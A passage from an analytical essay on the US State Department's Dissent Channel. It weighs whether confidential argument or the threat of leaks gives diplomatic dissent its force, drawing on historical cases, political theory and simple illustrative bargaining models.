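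Some diplomats would restrict dissent further. Peccia, for example, wrote that "real dissent" should be reserved for whoever is closest to carrying out the policy, and accused the signers of a mass dissent of seeking glory at no risk. A letter in The Foreign Service Journal (2017) replied that he had no way of knowing their motives. The reply is fair, since a thousand people can sign a good argument. But a Secretary who receives one may still pay more attention to the number of signers than to the argument.

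Secretary of State Antony Blinken defended confidentiality when a congressional committee demanded a dissent cable from the embassy in Kabul. The cable had warned that the Afghan government might collapse as the Taliban advanced, according to USAGM, the US government's international broadcasting agency. Blinken offered a briefing on its contents, but the committee issued a subpoena instead. He told lawmakers that sharing such cables could deter future dissenters, who count on the department to protect their identities, Government Executive (2023) reported. The diplomats' union agreed and called sharing the cable and its signers' names a "red line", according to Federal News Network. Blinken also stood to benefit from secrecy, because the cable bore on his handling of the withdrawal from Afghanistan.

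Leaks may also make leaders less willing to ask for advice. In 2017 State Department lawyers warned Secretary Rex Tillerson that leaks discourage senior officials from seeking candid views, and recommended the Dissent Channel as the alternative. Someone leaked their memo to the Washington Post, The Week noted.

William Burns, a career diplomat who became deputy secretary of state and then director of the CIA, makes a broader case for private candour in *A Letter to America's Discarded Public Servants* (Burns, 2025). He writes that officials have a duty to carry out decisions they dislike, to voice their concerns "within appropriate channels", and to resign if they cannot in good conscience obey. When he led secret talks with Iran, he needed diplomats and intelligence officers to question his judgement. He contrasts this with Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in 2022, which Putin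 made among advisers who shared his assumptions or had learned not to challenge them.

Burns does not mention the Dissent Channel or leaks. His examples concern advisers who worked closely with a leader, so they are weak evidence that a formal message from a stranger would have the same effect. The Congressional Research Service reports that a different former diplomat, Nicholas Burns, stressed the importance of keeping Dissent Channel messages confidential. He was the department's third-ranking official under George W. Bush.

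### Arguing, bargaining and closed doors

Political theorists have a more general explanation of why secrecy might help people persuade each other. It starts from the distinction between arguing and bargaining that the social scientist Jon Elster developed in his work on constitution-making. Arguing means offering reasons, which succeed only if the listener finds them convincing, while bargaining means making threats or promises, which succeed only if the listener believes that the speaker can and will carry them out. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster (1995) lists troops, crowds and foreign powers among the resources that have backed such threats.

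Elster also distinguishes a threat, which concerns something the speaker controls, from a warning, which concerns something outside the speaker's control. The officer who told Washington in 1978 that Mobutu's regime in Zaire would eventually fall was giving a warning, because he had no power to bring it down. His prediction could influence the department only if officials believed it. An officer who says she will resign or go to the newspapers unless the policy changes is making a threat, which can work even on a Secretary who thinks her analysis is wrong.

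The first argument for confidentiality is that vanity makes people reluctant to abandon positions they have taken in public. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 met in secret. James Madison later explained that if they had committed themselves in public, they would have felt bound to stay consistent, whereas in private a delegate could give up an opinion as soon as he stopped believing it.

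Elster's opposite case is the French assembly of 1789, which debated in public. Radical delegates insisted on roll-call votes, which let people circulate lists in Paris of those who had opposed radical measures. Many delegates spoke and voted against their own convictions out of fear. Elster thinks this fear did much to defeat proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto.

The political scientist David Stasavage has used formal models to show that people may posture in public even if they are neither vain nor afraid. In these models, voters are unsure whether their representative is loyal to them. If they can watch the negotiations, even a loyal representative has to take a harder line than the facts justify or risk looking disloyal. Talks then break down more often, and listeners learn little from what anyone says. When talks are private, a hard line can't impress voters, so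 representatives can act on what they know about the policy. But voters then find it harder to tell whether their representative is serving them.

Elster describes another cost of secrecy. Delegates who meet in private no longer need to present their demands as good for everyone, so they bargain more openly for their own interests. Madison's notes from Philadelphia contain both fine reasoning and some very hard bargains. Elster therefore recommends that committees meet in private and the full assembly meet in public.

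Simone Chambers, a political theorist, also sees dangers in both settings. Speakers in public may flatter their audience and protect their image, while speakers in private may rely on narrow interests they could not defend openly. She told IVN, a political news site, that people who deliberate in private must be prepared to give reasons for doing so.

Theorists disagree about how to weigh secrecy against publicity. *Secret Government* (2021) defends closed deliberation in legislatures, but only if participants are carefully chosen and outside mechanisms hold them accountable. In *Por que o ideal deliberativo justifica a publicidade*, Pitseys examined the negotiations over Belgium's state reform of 2010–2011 and concluded that nobody can show that publicity damages deliberation more than closed doors do.

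If these theories apply to the Dissent Channel, secrecy should let a Secretary accept an objection without appearing to give in. It should also let a memo's author admit the weak points of her case without revealing them to the policy's opponents. And it should give the Secretary less reason to suspect the author of writing for someone else. Henry Kissinger had that suspicion about the Dhaka telegram of 1971, although he opposed what the signers wanted regardless.

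However, dissenters who use the channel often object to a policy that the president has already announced, whereas Madison's delegates to the constitutional convention had not yet taken public positions on the questions before them. Even if the objection stays secret, people will notice if the government reverses an announced policy. Secrecy should therefore help most with decisions that leaders have not announced or that few people follow.

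The delegates in Philadelphia also debated for nearly four months, while a dissenter usually gets a single reply. Ford opposes leaking dissent messages because he thinks they belong in an internal debate. But he told The Washington Diplomat that the channel produces "a one-time exchange" and not a real debate, which leaves little room for discussion to change anyone's mind.

### Three quiet successes and several failures

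The best public evidence of private persuasion comes from Bird, who interviewed dozens of people in 1984 and described more than twenty dissent messages. Press coverage played no known part in the three that had the most effect.

One came from an officer in Geneva. Gregory Newell, the assistant secretary responsible for the United Nations, had ordered American delegations to oppose all new spending by any UN body. The officer pointed out that this rule could work against the Reagan administration's aims. If someone proposed a UN study of human rights in Soviet-occupied Afghanistan, American delegates would have to vote against it, even though Washington would probably have welcomed a report that embarrassed the Soviet Union. He suggested letting each delegation decide how to vote.

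Newell objected strongly, but Elliott Abrams, the assistant secretary for humanitarian affairs, supported the cable. The dispute went twice to the Under Secretary for Political Affairs and the Deputy Secretary. They kept Newell's rule but allowed Jeane Kirkpatrick, the ambassador to the UN, to instruct a delegation to vote for a new budget item.

The Geneva officer asked for a better way to pursue goals the leaders already had, so they could accept his point without giving up anything they valued. He also needed Abrams's support. It is unclear whether the cable persuaded Abrams or was useful to him in a dispute with Newell, and the outcome seems to owe as much to a bargain between two offices as to the argument itself.

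The cable from Panama dealt with a simpler problem. An officer reported that the Pan-American Highway was dangerous enough for American travellers to need warning signs, and the signs went up. Bird counts this as the only clear policy change in his main list of cables. The officer had information that Washington lacked, and the remedy was cheap. Even here, officials may have been thinking about how an ignored written warning would look if travellers were later killed. The case shows that the channel can carry useful facts, but not that it can settle a serious disagreement.

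The third message concerned Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge had killed more than a million people before Vietnam invaded and drove them from power in January 1979. The Carter administration decided to vote to let the Khmer Rouge delegation keep Cambodia's seat at the UN. Junior officers at the American mission to the UN drafted a dissent. Don McHenry, who soon became ambassador there, disagreed with them but thought their argument deserved a serious debate, and he helped them rewrite the dissent.

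The message changed Secretary Cyrus Vance's mind, but the East Asia bureau pressed him until he returned to the original decision. A diplomat who agreed with the bureau told Bird that unseating the Khmer Rouge would have alienated America's partners in Southeast Asia and rewarded Vietnam for its invasion.

This is the most impressive of the three cases because junior officers changed a Secretary of State's mind on an important question, with a senior colleague's help but apparently without outside pressure. Vance's second change of mind also fits the theory, since he could hear both sides and reverse himself twice without public embarrassment. But while the channel got the junior officers a hearing, it did not give them the same access as their opponents in the bureau, who could keep talking to Vance after the dissenters had sent their message.

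The Geneva and Cambodia messages both concerned votes that American diplomats had to cast. A desk officer told Bird that he did not read embassy cables when he was busy, and that an "action memo" made a difference because it required a policymaker to tick yes or no. A dissent may therefore have a better chance if it arrives when an official has to decide something anyway.

Bird also found messages that failed despite being secret, and in some cases despite being right:

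- Jack Perry protested in 1972 against the Christmas bombing of North Vietnam, with no effect on policy.
- Thomas Boyatt, the director of Cypriot affairs, objected in 1974 to Kissinger's policy on Cyprus and lost his post within days. The department took five months to answer and then only acknowledged receipt.
- Samuel Peale, deputy head of the embassy in the United Arab Emirates, objected in 1975 to renewing diplomatic relations with Sudan, where two American diplomats had been murdered. His ambassador called the reply "typically mealy-mouthed".
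- An officer in Poland predicted that the government was about to impose martial law. It did so shortly afterwards, before anyone in Washington had answered.

Secrecy did not always protect the author either. Arthur Purcell, the labour officer in Australia who sent so many messages in 1977, disagreed with his embassy about how much influence communists had in the trade unions. His ambassador refused to endorse his reporting, and Purcell received the lowest evaluation of his career. In 1978 the Foreign Service Grievance Board ruled that his superiors, who knew who he was without any leak, had "penalized" him for using the channel. It removed the ratings from his file, but by then he had retired.

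### Weighing the insiders' evidence

Berndt and Holzer write that recent dissents have led to new policies but cannot give details because the department keeps those messages classified. The Congressional Research Service also notes that secrecy makes the channel's effects hard to judge. The few messages that have become public are probably a biased sample. An officer whose private argument succeeds has no reason to leak it, while a bitter dispute that the dissenters are losing is much more likely to reach a reporter. The record of leaked dissents may make the channel look less effective than it is.

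But secrecy does not explain the lack of older examples. Berndt and Holzer quote two of the declassified early messages, on Zaire and Guatemala, and neither seems to have brought about what its author wanted, even if its predictions were good. Mobutu ruled Zaire until 1997, with American support for most of that time, and General Ríos Montt stayed in office in Guatemala until another general overthrew him in August 1983.

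Historians could look for better examples. The National Security Archive has obtained replies as well as messages, including some from Warren Christopher and Paul Wolfowitz. Comparing a reply with later policy papers on the same country could show whether officials later used an argument they had first rejected.

Bird's interviews allow a rough estimate in the meantime. The Panama cable changed policy and the Geneva cable modified it, so two of more than twenty messages succeeded. If the same share held for all 404 messages on file, fewer than 40 would have had a visible effect, or less than one a year. The true number could well be lower, because officials are more likely to remember a cable that caused a fight in the Secretary's office than one that nobody read. Kopp, who wants dissent to remain confidential, concedes that only "a handful" of messages have affected policy.

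The people who vouch for the channel also have reasons to think well of it. Holzer oversaw it, Berndt works for the department, and Blinken used it to show that he welcomed criticism. They know things about it that outsiders don't, but their measures of success can be very easy to meet. Alfred Atherton, the personnel chief whom Bird questioned in 1984, took falling use as a possible sign of success, while Berndt and Holzer count "continued use" as one. If heavy and light use are both good signs, the number of messages can't show whether the channel works.

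The claim that dissent influences policy slowly is more plausible, but it is hard to test because few people write down where they first met an idea. A dissent can make an alternative familiar to officials, who may return to it when circumstances change. American policy on Cambodia eventually moved towards what the junior officers had wanted. In July 1990 the United States stopped supporting the coalition that held the country's UN seat, which included the Khmer Rouge. But Vietnam had withdrawn its army the year before and the Cold War was ending, so the change is easy to explain without a dissent message from more than a decade earlier. Better evidence would be a memo or memoir in which one of the officials responsible mentioned the junior officers' argument.

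## The case that the prospect of publicity gives dissent its force

Leaders sometimes accept an objection that has not convinced them, because rejecting it looks more damaging. On this view, a dissent message has influence because somebody may leak it to a newspaper. A Secretary of State who rejects it has to imagine defending that decision in public, and the quality of the message's argument matters less than how the rejection would look in the news.

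### From leaving to disclosing

The idea builds on the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Easy exit can weaken voice, since people who can leave have less reason to complain. But managers also take a complaint more seriously if the person making it might leave. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006) quotes Hirschman's remark that "the effectiveness of the voice mechanism is strengthened by the possibility of exit" and models it as a game between an organisation's leaders and its members.

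The two sides disagree over a policy, which can take any value x between 0 and 1. The members receive x and the leaders receive 1 − x. If the members leave, they receive q_C and the leaders receive q_L. These amounts add up to less than 1, so some agreement always leaves both sides better off than they would be if the members left. Before the leaders set the policy, the members decide whether to organise, which reduces their payoff by w.

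Leaders make unorganised members a take-it-or-leave-it offer that is just enough to keep them, so these members get x = q_C, which is what they would have after a break. Organised members can bargain. Gehlbach assumes that the two sides then split the gain from avoiding a break equally, so x = (1 + q_C − q_L)/2, where q_L is what the leaders would have after a break. Organised members therefore gain from anything that makes a break worse for the leaders. If a break would leave members with 0.2 and leaders with 0.4, unorganised members get 0.2 and organised members get 0.4. If it would leave leaders with only 0.2, organised members get 0.5, while unorganised members still get 0.2.

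The possibility of exit affects the policy in this game even though nobody ever leaves, because the leaders always concede enough to prevent it. Gehlbach concludes that counting exits and complaints reveals little about how they interact, and that researchers should look at the policy the leaders chose. The result depends on the strong assumptions that all members are alike and that everyone knows what everyone else wants. But it is a useful warning against judging the influence of leaks by how many there are.

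Resignation is a weak threat for most diplomats. Kopp cites a count of 266 Foreign Service officers who resigned in 1968, four-fifths of them junior. Some presumably left for reasons other than Vietnam, and the war went on for years. In Gehlbach's terms, q_L was high because the department could replace a junior officer fairly easily. A newspaper story can hurt leaders much more than a resignation, and an official who leaks a document can keep her job if nobody identifies her.

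Disclosure also differs from exit because the dissenter doesn't control it. An officer can offer not to resign in return for a concession, but can't guarantee that a memo won't leak. Anyone with a copy can give it to a reporter, including a co-signer who thinks the concession is too small or an official in Washington who dislikes the Secretary.

A leak also needs an audience with some power over the leaders. In the model in *Whistleblowing* (Ting 2008), an employee's effort determines the quality of a project, and a manager decides whether to approve it and whether to discipline the employee. The employee can reveal the project's quality to a politician, who may then override the manager. A newspaper can't overrule a Secretary of State, so a leak has force only if its readers include people who can make trouble for him, such as the president, members of Congress or voters.

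In Ting's model, protecting employees who go over their manager's head may make it harder for managers to motivate their staff to work hard. An organisation can instead protect some kinds of complaint and punish others. In Austen-Smith and Feddersen's *Public Disclosure, Private Revelation or Silence* (2008), a manager announces penalties for various actions, and an employee who has seen wrongdoing chooses between saying nothing, reporting it privately and going public. Neither knows how much the other cares about the public good compared with personal gain. The State Department's rules similarly protect dissent messages but punish their disclosure, and the department can't be sure which employees the punishment will deter.

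### A simple model of the threat

A single inequality can include both persuasion and publicity. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Leaders give way when

v + p_r·D_r − p_c·D_c > c

Here v is the value leaders now see in the change the dissenters want, and c is the harm the change would do the leaders, for example by angering an ally or forcing an embarrassing reversal. The chance that the message leaks is p_r if leaders refuse and p_c if they concede. D_r and D_c are the damage a leak would do them in each case.

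People who believe in confidential argument expect a good message to raise v above c, while those who believe in the force of publicity think leaders may concede even when v is zero, because refusing exposes them to an expected loss of p_r·D_r.

Suppose that each signer independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the message. A message with n signers then has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of leaking, which is 1 percent for one signer, 40 percent for 51 (the number who signed the Syria memo) and nearly 100 percent for 1,000. Let the damage be 100 from a leak after a refusal and 30 from conceding. Suppose also that the argument has not persuaded the leaders at all, and that nobody leaks once the leaders concede.

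If one officer signs the message, the leaders expect to lose only 1 by refusing, so they refuse. If 51 sign, the leaders expect to lose 40 by refusing, which is more than the 30 they would lose by conceding, so they concede. It takes at least 36 signers to make them concede.

The result depends heavily on the leak rate. If each signer had a one in a thousand chance of leaking, the message would need 357 signers. The 1 percent rate is probably too high for routine messages, because only about 1 percent of all dissent messages up to 2017 are known to have leaked, and some of them had several signers.

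Argument and pressure can also add up. If the message has partly convinced the leaders, so that v is 20, the risk of a leak only has to supply the remaining 10, and 11 signers are enough. An outsider who saw the leaders concede could not tell whether the argument or the risk had decided the matter. The leaders would have good reason to credit the argument in public, since admitting that they feared a leak would encourage more leaks.

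### When publicity exerts no pressure

A threat works only before it is carried out, while leaders still have something to lose. They must also expect to lose less if they concede.

A petition with 1,000 signers can fail on both counts. If it will leak whatever the leaders do, and the damage is 100 either way, the two leak terms cancel. The leaders then concede only if v is greater than c, so the dissenters must again rely on their argument, and they have to win it in public, where leaders find it harder to change their minds.

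In practice, a concession might reduce the chance of a leak without removing it. The table assumes that a concession cuts each signer's chance of leaking from 1 percent to 0.2 percent and that a leak does damage of 100 either way. The pressure is the difference between the expected losses with and without the concession.

| Signers | Chance of a leak after refusal | Chance of a leak after concession | Pressure on leaders |
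|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.8 |
| 12 | 11% | 2% | 9.0 |
| 51 | 40% | 10% | 30.4 |
| 200 | 87% | 33% | 53.6 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 86% | 13.5 |

The pressure peaks at about 200 signers and then falls. If it takes a pressure of 30 to win a concession, 51 signers are just enough and 1,000 are too many, because with so many copies in circulation a concession can't keep the matter quiet. The position of the peak depends on the invented rates, but pressure rises and then falls in any version of the model where a concession makes each signer less likely to leak without stopping leaks altogether.

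A leaked memo may also do less damage if leaders have already changed the policy, because the story is smaller. If the damage in that case is only 20, the petition with 1,000 signers exerts a pressure of 80 and the leaders give way. Large petitions can therefore keep their force if a concession greatly reduces the damage from a leak.

For some leaders, a leak does more damage after a concession than after a refusal. A president who campaigned against the bureaucracy may look weak to his supporters if he yields to it and strong if he defies it. If a leak would do damage of 10 after a refusal and 60 after a concession, a petition that is certain to leak makes him less likely to concede. The argument would have to be worth more than 80 to him, instead of the 30 required without a leak. Sean Spicer's public suggestion that the travel ban dissenters "can go" is what we would expect from a White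 House that saw little to lose by refusing.

The model also treats "leaders" as one person. A recipient who already agrees with the dissenters, as John Kerry largely did over Syria, may welcome a leak because it helps him in an argument with his own superior.

Once a newspaper has printed a memo, much of the damage is done, and a concession can't undo it. Some pressure returns if leaders must make the same decision again, as with the annual child soldiers list, because each new refusal can become a new story. Pressure doesn't return this way after a memo about a single military operation, because leaders don't face the same decision again.

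Frequent leaks may also weaken the threat. *Whistleblowing and compliance in the judicial hierarchy* models a lower court that may disobey a higher one and a whistleblower who can raise the alarm but bears some burden for doing so. An alarm is most informative when it is rare, and beyond a certain point, raising it more often makes lower courts less compliant. Some of this reasoning probably applies to government departments, though they differ from courts. If officials leaked every policy they disliked, the public would learn little from a leak about how bad a policy was. Leaders who expected a leak whatever they decided would have no reason to change course to avoid one.

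### Leaders who expect a leak

This pressure depends on how likely leaders think a leak is, so dissenters need not threaten anyone. A loyal officer who would never speak to a reporter can still put pressure on a Secretary who distrusts the officer's colleagues. Henry Kissinger suspected that the signers in Dhaka had written their telegram for the press, and within hours he and William Rogers were planning for the news story.

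Rogers and Kissinger planned for a leak without reconsidering the policy, which points to a gap in the simple model. Besides refusing or conceding, leaders can make a leak less likely by calling in copies, or less harmful by preparing an answer, as these two did. Suppose the leaders facing 51 signers can halve the chance of a leak, from 40 to 20 percent, by spending 5 on tighter control of the document. Their expected loss from refusing is now 25, including the 5 spent. That is less than the 30 they would lose by conceding, so they refuse.

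Officials can tighten control before anyone writes a formal dissent. Lars Hydle, a young officer at the Saigon embassy in 1967, recalled that his superiors told him to suppress negative reports in case somebody leaked them and opponents used them "against the policy". According to Kopp, the journalist David Halberstam thought this suppression encouraged leaks to reporters like him.

In *The Leaky Leviathan*, a study of why the US government rarely punishes leaks, the law professor Pozen (2013) notes that policymakers who expect leaks put less in writing. He also accepts that the fear of leaks may make them more secretive and risk-averse, and may bias them towards short operations that involve few people. These reactions could deprive leaders of candid advice, including from dissenters.

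But Pozen thinks that the expectation of leaks also restrains governments. If the public believes that secrets usually come out, it can expect officials to avoid doing things they would be ashamed to see in print. The prospect of exposure also discourages lying. Anonymous officials had revealed so much about the CIA's drone operations in Yemen, for example, that denying that the programme existed would have been pointless.

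If this is right, publicity has some of its influence before anyone dissents. When an official drops a proposal because he imagines the headline, his staff have nothing to object to, so the effect would not appear in any study of dissent messages.

### Predictions about signers, timing and press interest

The publicity account implies that a message from several dozen officials should win more concessions than one from a single officer. A petition with a thousand signers should win fewer than one with several dozen, unless a concession would greatly soften the story. People who think dissent works through confidential argument can also explain why several dozen officials would win more than one, because agreement among 51 specialists is itself evidence that a policy is failing and may raise v.

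Extra signers may add pressure only within a narrow range. Kopp believes that a memo with 1,000 signers, "or even 50", is sure to leak. If so, officials could not keep a message like the Syria memo quiet by making a concession, and the pressure would be greatest for messages with perhaps ten or twenty signers.

If the prospect of publicity gives dissent its force, leaders are likely to be most willing to concede after they receive a memo but before a reporter does. A leak before delivery is likely to achieve the least, because it leaves no time for a private concession. The risk of a leak would grow while the dissenters wait for a reply, so a Secretary who plans to concede should do so early.

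If the prospect of publicity gives dissent its force, leaks should also follow refusals more often than concessions. But people who think dissent works through confidential argument expect the same, so this pattern doesn't help distinguish the two accounts.

If leaders respond to the threat of publicity, equally good arguments should succeed more often on subjects that newspapers like to cover, whereas if they respond to private persuasion, dissent should do best on obscure or unannounced decisions. The case of the warning signs on the Pan-American Highway in Panama fits persuasion better, because a dangerous road would have been a minor news story at most.

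In *State Department Leakers Undermine Diplomacy*, a 2026 article in The American Spectator, Phillip Linderman complained that major outlets increasingly rely on leaked State Department documents. Linderman chairs the Ben Franklin Fellowship and sits on the board of the Center for Immigration Studies. He pointed to stories on the deportation of migrants to Cameroon, visa restrictions and the Iran war's effects on the Muslim world. The leaked documents he described were ordinary cables and correspondence, but reporters would probably be quick to take up a leaked dissent message on any of these subjects.

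A fair test would have to account for c, the cost of changing the policy. Famous policies are usually the hardest to reverse, so the policies that interest newspapers tend to have a high c as well as a high D_r. A simple comparison of famous and obscure policies could therefore miss a real effect of publicity.

### The objection that nobody elected the leaker

Even if the threat works, officials may have no right to use it. Linderman argues that leakers sabotage policies that millions of Americans voted for. He thinks an official who loses the internal argument should carry out the policy or resign.

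The political theorist Rahul Sagar has developed the objection more fully. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, set out his main arguments before replying to them:

- Citizens have neither elected leakers nor consented to their decisions, and no elected representative has appointed them to decide what the public should know. A leaker who overrides the president, Congress and the courts weakens the authority that voters gave those institutions.
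- An anonymous leaker hides her motives, which may be malicious, so the public can't judge them. Sagar thinks she should identify herself.
- She sees only part of the picture. She may not know what constraints the decision-makers faced or what harm the disclosure will do.

In *Live and Let Leak*, a review of Sagar's book, the press critic Shafer (2014) explains that Sagar would keep unauthorised disclosure of classified material illegal but let officials disregard the law under five conditions. Among other things, the disclosure must be based on evidence and reveal real wrongdoing or an abuse of public authority.

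Most dissent messages would fail the wrongdoing condition. The Syria signers thought Obama was making a mistake, but he had the right to decide against air strikes. The child soldiers memo comes closer to meeting the condition because it alleged a breach of the law. Whoever gave it to Reuters would still have failed Sagar's test of openness by remaining anonymous.

Shafer calls these conditions too impractical and too restrictive, and thinks Sagar overestimates the damage leaks cause. Kumar and Santoro answer the objection about democracy by arguing that a leaker who provides evidence of wrongdoing appeals to the citizens, who are the ultimate source of democratic authority. They think anonymous disclosure is better than silence if it serves the public interest, rests on proper evidence and spares the official unfair risks that disclosure by name would bring. They also find Sagar's demand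 for knowledge too strict, since everyone makes hard choices with incomplete information.

But Kumar and Santoro agree that disclosure is unjustified when an organisation has an established internal procedure for dealing with concerns, unless that procedure is too limited or gets in the way of correcting the wrong. How much the Dissent Channel weakens the case for leaking therefore depends on whether officials give objections a real hearing or merely send polite replies.

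Their defence also fits a leak better than the threat of one. A leak puts the evidence before citizens, who can judge it. If leaders concede because they fear a leak, the policy changes and the public may never hear why. Unelected officials have then used the public's likely anger as leverage without consulting it.

One answer is that leaders remain free to refuse. Publicity hurts them mainly when voters, Congress or the courts object to what they learn, so it poses little threat to a popular policy. On this reasoning, elected leaders still make the decision, but the dissenters make them consider how the people they answer to would react.

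This answer is persuasive for policies that leaders hide because the public would dislike them. It is weaker when a leak does harm that doesn't depend on public disapproval, such as wrecking a negotiation or alarming an ally before voters have formed any opinion. A leak can also mislead voters, because a dissent message presents one side of the case. Pozen thinks slanted leaks tend to provoke further leaks that correct them, but after the Syria leak readers had the dissenters' case without an official answer to it.

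### Why governments tolerate leaks

The threat of publicity requires a realistic chance that someone will leak, and governments could try to eliminate that chance. Pozen found that by 2013 the US government had brought only about a dozen prosecutions over leaks to the media in the 96 years since Congress passed the Espionage Act, the main law against disclosing defence secrets. About eight came under Obama. Lesser punishments, such as dismissal or a fine, seemed only slightly more common.

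Leakers are seldom punished, and the usual explanation is that they are hard to catch and that a trial could reveal more secrets. Pozen thinks leaders also benefit from leaks. He distinguishes a true leak, which nobody authorised, from a "plant", which the leadership arranged, and a "pleak", which falls somewhere between. Senior officials use plants and pleaks to test ideas, influence Congress or signal to foreign governments without taking responsibility. If the government punished every true leak, Pozen argues, observers would realise that the unpunished disclosures were official, and planting would lose much of its value.

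Tolerating leaks also helps a president win trust. A government that classifies tens of millions of items a year looks as if it has something to hide, and people may be more willing to give it power if they believe serious abuses will become public. Pozen adds that a system with no unauthorised leaks would be worse than the present one, because the president could declassify whatever suited him and keep everything else secret. He considers it too simple to object that leaks are an attack on democracy, since elected leaders have chosen to permit many of them.

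Sagar (2013) answers in *Creaky Leviathan* that presidents tolerate true leaks mostly because they can't stop them. If prosecutors routinely forced American journalists to reveal their sources, leakers would take their documents to foreign publishers. Lie detectors are unreliable, and newspapers and civil liberties groups attack any crackdown, with support from the many Americans who distrust secrecy. Sagar also doubts that letting true leaks go unpunished hides planted stories very well, because experienced observers can often work out who planted a story by asking who gains from it.

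Sagar's other reply is that nobody can add up the benefits and harms of tolerating leaks. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance may have intimidated al-Qaeda, but they may also have helped China to protect its plans for the South China Sea. Sagar would therefore judge leaks one at a time, praising those that reveal serious wrongdoing and criticising or punishing the rest. Yet in a passage that Pozen cites, he calls the possibility of leaks the most effective guarantee that officials can't systematically use secrecy to their own advantage.

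Pozen's theory explains plants and pleaks better than it explains leaked dissent. Dissent messages usually come from working-level officials, and Sagar points out that the informal sanctions that restrain senior leakers have little effect on them. A president gains little from a leak that shows his own diplomats calling his policy a failure, and he could punish the leaker without exposing his own dealings with the press, if he could find the leaker. That search is difficult when the leaker could be any of 51 or 1,000 signers, or any official who received the message. The practical obstacles Sagar describes probably better explain why leaders still face this threat.

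## The case that the channel keeps dissent from the public

Leakers are hard to catch, so a government that wants fewer leaks may do better to give officials somewhere else to take their objections. The historian Hannah Gurman thinks the Dissent Channel has served mainly as that alternative. She makes the case in *The Dissent Papers* (2012), a book about dissenting American diplomats since the 1940s, and in several articles. In her account, the State Department offered diplomats a hearing from senior officials in exchange for not taking their objections to the public.

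### A trade of audiences

Gurman described this exchange in *Inside Hillary's plumbers unit*, a Salon article that appeared after WikiLeaks began publishing 250,000 State Department cables in November 2010. She compared the department's response to that leak with how the Nixon administration handled the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that newspapers published in June 1971. Nixon set up the "plumbers", a White House unit that used burglary to fight leaks. The State Department also tried to keep diplomatic cables from the public, especially critical ones, and Gurman counts the new channel among those efforts.

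Nixon's private remarks suggest that he would have preferred to punish dissenters. "We never fire anybody," he complained to Henry Kissinger, in a conversation Gurman quotes in The Nation. But his administration publicly praised dissent. William Macomber, the under secretary who had started the department's management reforms, said that nobody had pushed harder for the right to dissent than he had. "But we want to keep it in the house," he added.

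Macomber also told reporters that he wanted dissent to reach people with the authority to act on it. Gurman finds this misleading and cites the 1971 Dhaka telegram as proof, since Nixon and Kissinger were never likely to turn against Pakistan. The example is weaker than she suggests because the telegram predates the channel. But William Rogers's alarm at how widely the telegram was distributed shows why leaders might have wanted such a channel.

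In a book excerpt that AFSA, the diplomats' union, published, Gurman calls the channel "a form of public relations" that helped Nixon and later presidents look open to criticism. She thinks it has done little to change foreign policy, but regards that failure as a sign that it succeeded in "quelling internal dissent" in a way the public could support.

The channel also hid objections from other officials. According to a Foreign Policy In Focus review of *The Dissent Papers*, Gurman distinguishes "inside writing", addressed to the foreign policy establishment, from "outside writing", addressed to the public. Earlier dissenters could circulate a paper among sympathetic colleagues. Once dissents went straight to the Secretary, inside writing lost much of its influence, and some diplomats who opposed the Iraq war wrote for the public instead.

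### Kissinger, Congress and the Cyprus memorandum

Gurman's best evidence comes from 1975, when a House committee under Otis Pike was investigating how the government had used intelligence in recent crises. The committee subpoenaed the dissent memorandum that Thomas Boyatt, the director of Cypriot affairs, had sent to Kissinger in August 1974. Boyatt had warned for months that the Greek junta was planning to overthrow the president of Cyprus and that Turkey would then invade. Both had happened by the time he wrote the memorandum, which argued that Washington could have stopped the coup by telling the junta's leader plainly that it opposed him.

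Kissinger refused to give the committee Boyatt's memo. He wrote that officials "must enjoy a guarantee" that their advice would remain privileged if they were to give their best advice. He also invoked the 1950s, when Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies used diplomats' reports as evidence of a communist conspiracy. Kissinger instead offered a summary, and then an "amalgamation" in which Boyatt's paragraphs would appear unsigned among those of other dissenters.

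Pike replied that a dictionary would also contain all of Boyatt's words. He said that without names, the committee could not tell whether an opinion came "from the doorman or the ambassador". But the committee voted 8 to 5 to accept the amalgamation.

Gurman concludes that Kissinger used the protection of dissenters to protect himself, and Boyatt agrees. In a statement in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *On Dissent in Foreign Policy* (2023), Boyatt recalls swearing when he heard that Kissinger wanted to spare him retribution, because any retribution would come from the State Department itself. Kissinger had already removed him from his post. The Pike Committee knew who had written the memorandum and had questioned him twice, so hiding his name could do little to protect him. When Boyatt made the statement in March 2023, Antony Blinken was giving Congress a similar reason for withholding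 the Kabul cable.

Kissinger's general point still had some merit, since McCarthy's campaign had ruined the careers of diplomats who reported candidly from China. The Cyprus case shows that a Secretary can hide his own mistakes with a rule meant to protect dissenters, but not that the rule is usually used that way.

### Letting off steam

Boyatt nevertheless became one of the channel's defenders. He praised it for helping to "defuse the inevitable tensions policy disagreements generate". In 2011 he wrote that it had made senior officers more tolerant of differing views and that some messages had changed policy, either at once or eventually. Gurman accepts that the channel defuses tensions but concludes, less favorably, that an officer who has registered an objection and received a reply feels less need to tell anyone else, even if the policy stays the same.

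Some officers made this criticism decades before she did. In 1984 the Sages' Group, a working group within the Open Forum, reported that many colleagues saw the channel as "merely a management tool" for releasing pressure without influencing policy. According to Bird, the group drafted 17 proposals for reform. Its members wanted the Open Forum's chair to have a separate budget and a seat at the Secretary's staff meetings. They also wanted dissent messages to appear in the Open Forum's classified journal, which would have given the messages a wider audience without making them public.

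The Open Forum's members discussed the proposals that June. Peter Rodman, the new head of policy planning, told them the channel was working splendidly. Secretary George Shultz warned in a short speech that dissents must not leak, a concern Kissinger had raised in 1973. Shultz's warning fits Gurman's account well, though he could have believed that leaks would endanger candid advice.

Other officers thought the channel was useless. "The dissent channel is a crock," one told Bird. He recommended pressuring the ambassador, if necessary by hinting that the ambassador's wife might hear about her husband's interest in a young secretary. Another said a competent officer could always get a view back to Washington by ordinary means. He had once sent a blocked cable to his ambassador as a memo, correctly expecting the ambassador to order its transmission.

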